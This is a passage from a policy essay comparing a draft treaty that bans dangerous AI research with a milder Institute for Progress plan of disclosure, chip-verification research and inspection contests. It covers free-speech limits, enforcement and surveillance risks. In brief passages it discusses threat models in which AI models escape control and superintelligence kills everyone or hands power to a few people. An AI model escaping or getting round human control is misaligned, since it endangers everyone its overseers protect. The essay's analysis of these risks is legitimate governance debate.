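The draft would put the restrictions into law, and researchers' norms would help to enforce them. Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to want a respectable, legal job. They suggest that governments begin by restricting what researchers may publish and what funders may support, and they cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists will accept limits on dangerous work.

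Norms would matter most for whistleblowing. A researcher may report a colleague if they think the ban is sensible, or help to hide the work if they think it is foolish. Scher's 28 measures therefore include outreach to researchers, although outreach detects nothing by itself. Governments could also make compliance easier by offering researchers other work. After the Cold War, an international centre paid Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, partly so they wouldn't sell their skills elsewhere.

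Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that norms and other governance below the state level are not enough when people gain more by breaking a rule than they lose through disapproval, as they expect will happen with AI. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and the draft treaty would address it by adding prison and sanctions to the penalty for breaking the rules.

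### Censorship and the American courts

A ban on publishing research would face objections under the US First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine a scheme that would classify AI research as secret, much as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons, and conclude that it would be a "classic prior restraint", meaning that the government blocks publication instead of punishing it afterwards.

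Courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers because the government hadn't met its heavy burden of justifying a restraint. Under the test that Mark and Scher draw from the case, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country or its people.

In 1979 the government did persuade a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. But it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it. The government also had direct evidence of what a nuclear bomb can do. In September 2025 Mark and Scher could point to nothing comparable for AI. The break-in at Hugging Face came later, but it would be hard to convince a judge that it did irreparable damage to the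 nation.

A treaty can't override the Constitution, so it wouldn't solve the problem. The government would have a stronger legal position if it restricted what people do with chips. In *Bernstein*, a court treated source code as speech, but Mark and Scher find that courts have often upheld rules aimed at what software does. They think a licensing system for powerful models could survive if it had clear criteria, quick decisions and a right to go to court. Congress would first have to give an agency explicit authority.

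So American courts might well uphold the draft's limits on training but strike down its ban on teaching and publishing. That would leave a large gap in the treaty, since a published method can spread to every country at once.

### Defining the banned work

Scher doesn't try to say which research a treaty should ban, and the draft's wording leaves much for the technical body to decide. The draft would freely allow research on particular applications, provided it didn't advance general abilities. But people often can't tell in advance whether research will do so. The inventors of the transformer tested it mainly on translation, which looks like a particular application. An official reviewing a proposal for that work in 2017 could easily have approved it.

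For training above 10^22 FLOP, the draft avoids some of this difficulty by listing the methods that people may use. It forbids any other method until the technical body adds it to the list. This is much easier to check than a ban on dangerous ideas, but it doesn't cover small experiments, and it would block harmless improvements.

The rules would also need frequent revision. Mark and Scher write that an important American regulation normally goes through two reviews of up to 90 days each and a public comment period of at least 30 to 60 days. These steps can add up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. Methods improving threefold a year would become about twice as efficient in that time. Congress could allow a faster procedure, but researchers would have less chance to object.

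Unclear rules would particularly hinder safety research. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, so officials might treat it as an advance in capabilities. The draft would allow exceptions for safety evaluations, and researchers could still study existing models and do up to about $190,000 worth of further training on each. They could learn a lot from this work, but they couldn't study more capable models, and Amodei argues that researchers learn little from weak models about controlling strong ones.

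Scher and colleagues reply that building stronger models to make them safe is an irresponsible gamble, because the models may escape control before anyone has learned enough. Both arguments seem reasonable to me. Scher and colleagues would stop early and accept slower learning because they think a single mistake could be irreversible.

### Abusive governments and secret programmes

A government that tracks and questions researchers and monitors their computers could use the same powers against its critics. Scher accepts that officials could misuse many of the 28 measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and considers whistleblower schemes among the least dangerous.

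Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence might gain unrivalled power. They think control could end up with one to ten people. This is a serious reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but people who don't expect it soon would have to accept surveillance now to prevent a tyranny that may never happen.

Governments may also cheat. Under the draft, a researcher's government could send an official to observe an interview by foreign inspectors. The official might protect the researcher from mistreatment, but a researcher working on a secret state project is unlikely to reveal it in front of a government official.

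Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of great powers holding back a powerful military technology without having a substitute. They also note that the IAEA's intrusive inspections apply mostly to regional powers, and that great powers haven't accepted anything similar. One alternative they discuss is an international monopoly, in which a single organisation would develop the most advanced AI. It would need less intrusive monitoring, but countries would have to give up some sovereignty.

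The draft treaty relies on countries' self-interest. If superintelligence would kill everyone, a country that builds it in secret destroys itself too, so leaders who understand this should want the agreement to work. In the two-laboratory games, this is equivalent to assuming that the payoff for racing alone is 2 rather than 4. A government that believed it could control superintelligence would reject that assumption and would be the most likely to cheat.

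### A milder course

In an August 2026 report responding to the employees' letter on pacing, the Institute for Progress proposed preparing for restrictions without imposing them yet. It found good evidence that AI is taking over more AI research, but less evidence about how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. It therefore looked for measures that would have few downsides, or do some good, even if the danger turned out to be small.

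Its 23 recommendations include more openness about automated research. Companies would voluntarily publish figures such as how much of their research AI does and how often people check it. Congress would require them to disclose how they manage the risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would get at least $84 million a year and work out in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous and what should happen if a company reaches that point.

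The Institute for Progress thinks companies could then keep working. The government would encourage them to move chips and staff from the dangerous research to safety work, defences or services for customers. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

The report also recommends a consortium of government, industry and charities to develop better ways of checking what chips are doing. One method would be to measure a data centre's power use and infer what kind of work it is running. Another would be to rerun a small sample of its computations to check whether the owner described them honestly. A third would be to give a trusted AI system access to a company's secrets, ask it whether the company had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory.

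None of these methods is ready, and the institute's optimistic estimate is that barely 50 people in the world work on them. The institute proposes a contest in which teams would run small data centres under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. This is a sensible way to test an inspection system before two hostile governments have to depend on it.

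The Institute for Progress believes that a reliable international agreement today would probably require governments to use large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. Better tools would let them restrict only the most dangerous activities. The draft treaty also calls for such tools, and its suggested path to a treaty starts with similar research, along with exchanges of information between the United States and China.

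But the two plans treat China differently. The draft would give China an equal say and give up the American lead. The institute also wants talks with China, but would tighten chip controls to extend that lead and gain time.

### How much danger, and how much warning?

Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence built with methods like today's could kill everyone, and argue that even a 10% chance of this would justify their agreement. Their argument is more persuasive if the agreement would remove most of the danger. If secret programmes continued and the chance fell only from 10% to 9%, the case would be much weaker, though a one-point reduction in the risk of extinction would still be very valuable.

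The Institute for Progress treats catastrophe as plausible but uncertain, and gives more weight to the cures and economic growth that a long halt would delay. It also assumes that officials will see a dangerous threshold approaching and have time to act. The draft treaty doesn't rely on anyone recognising the threshold in advance. It also argues that once a model can do serious harm or automate AI research, governments have to control how people use it as well as how they train the next one, and that this requires far more intrusive monitoring.

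Events since August have made the institute's assumption look riskier. METR's redacted report on Anthropic suggests that the public may get little warning. Disclosure rules would help, but the institute hasn't said what level of automation should trigger restrictions, and its guidelines would take time to write. Meanwhile, companies keep buying chips and publishing more capable models, both of which would make the treaty harder to enforce.
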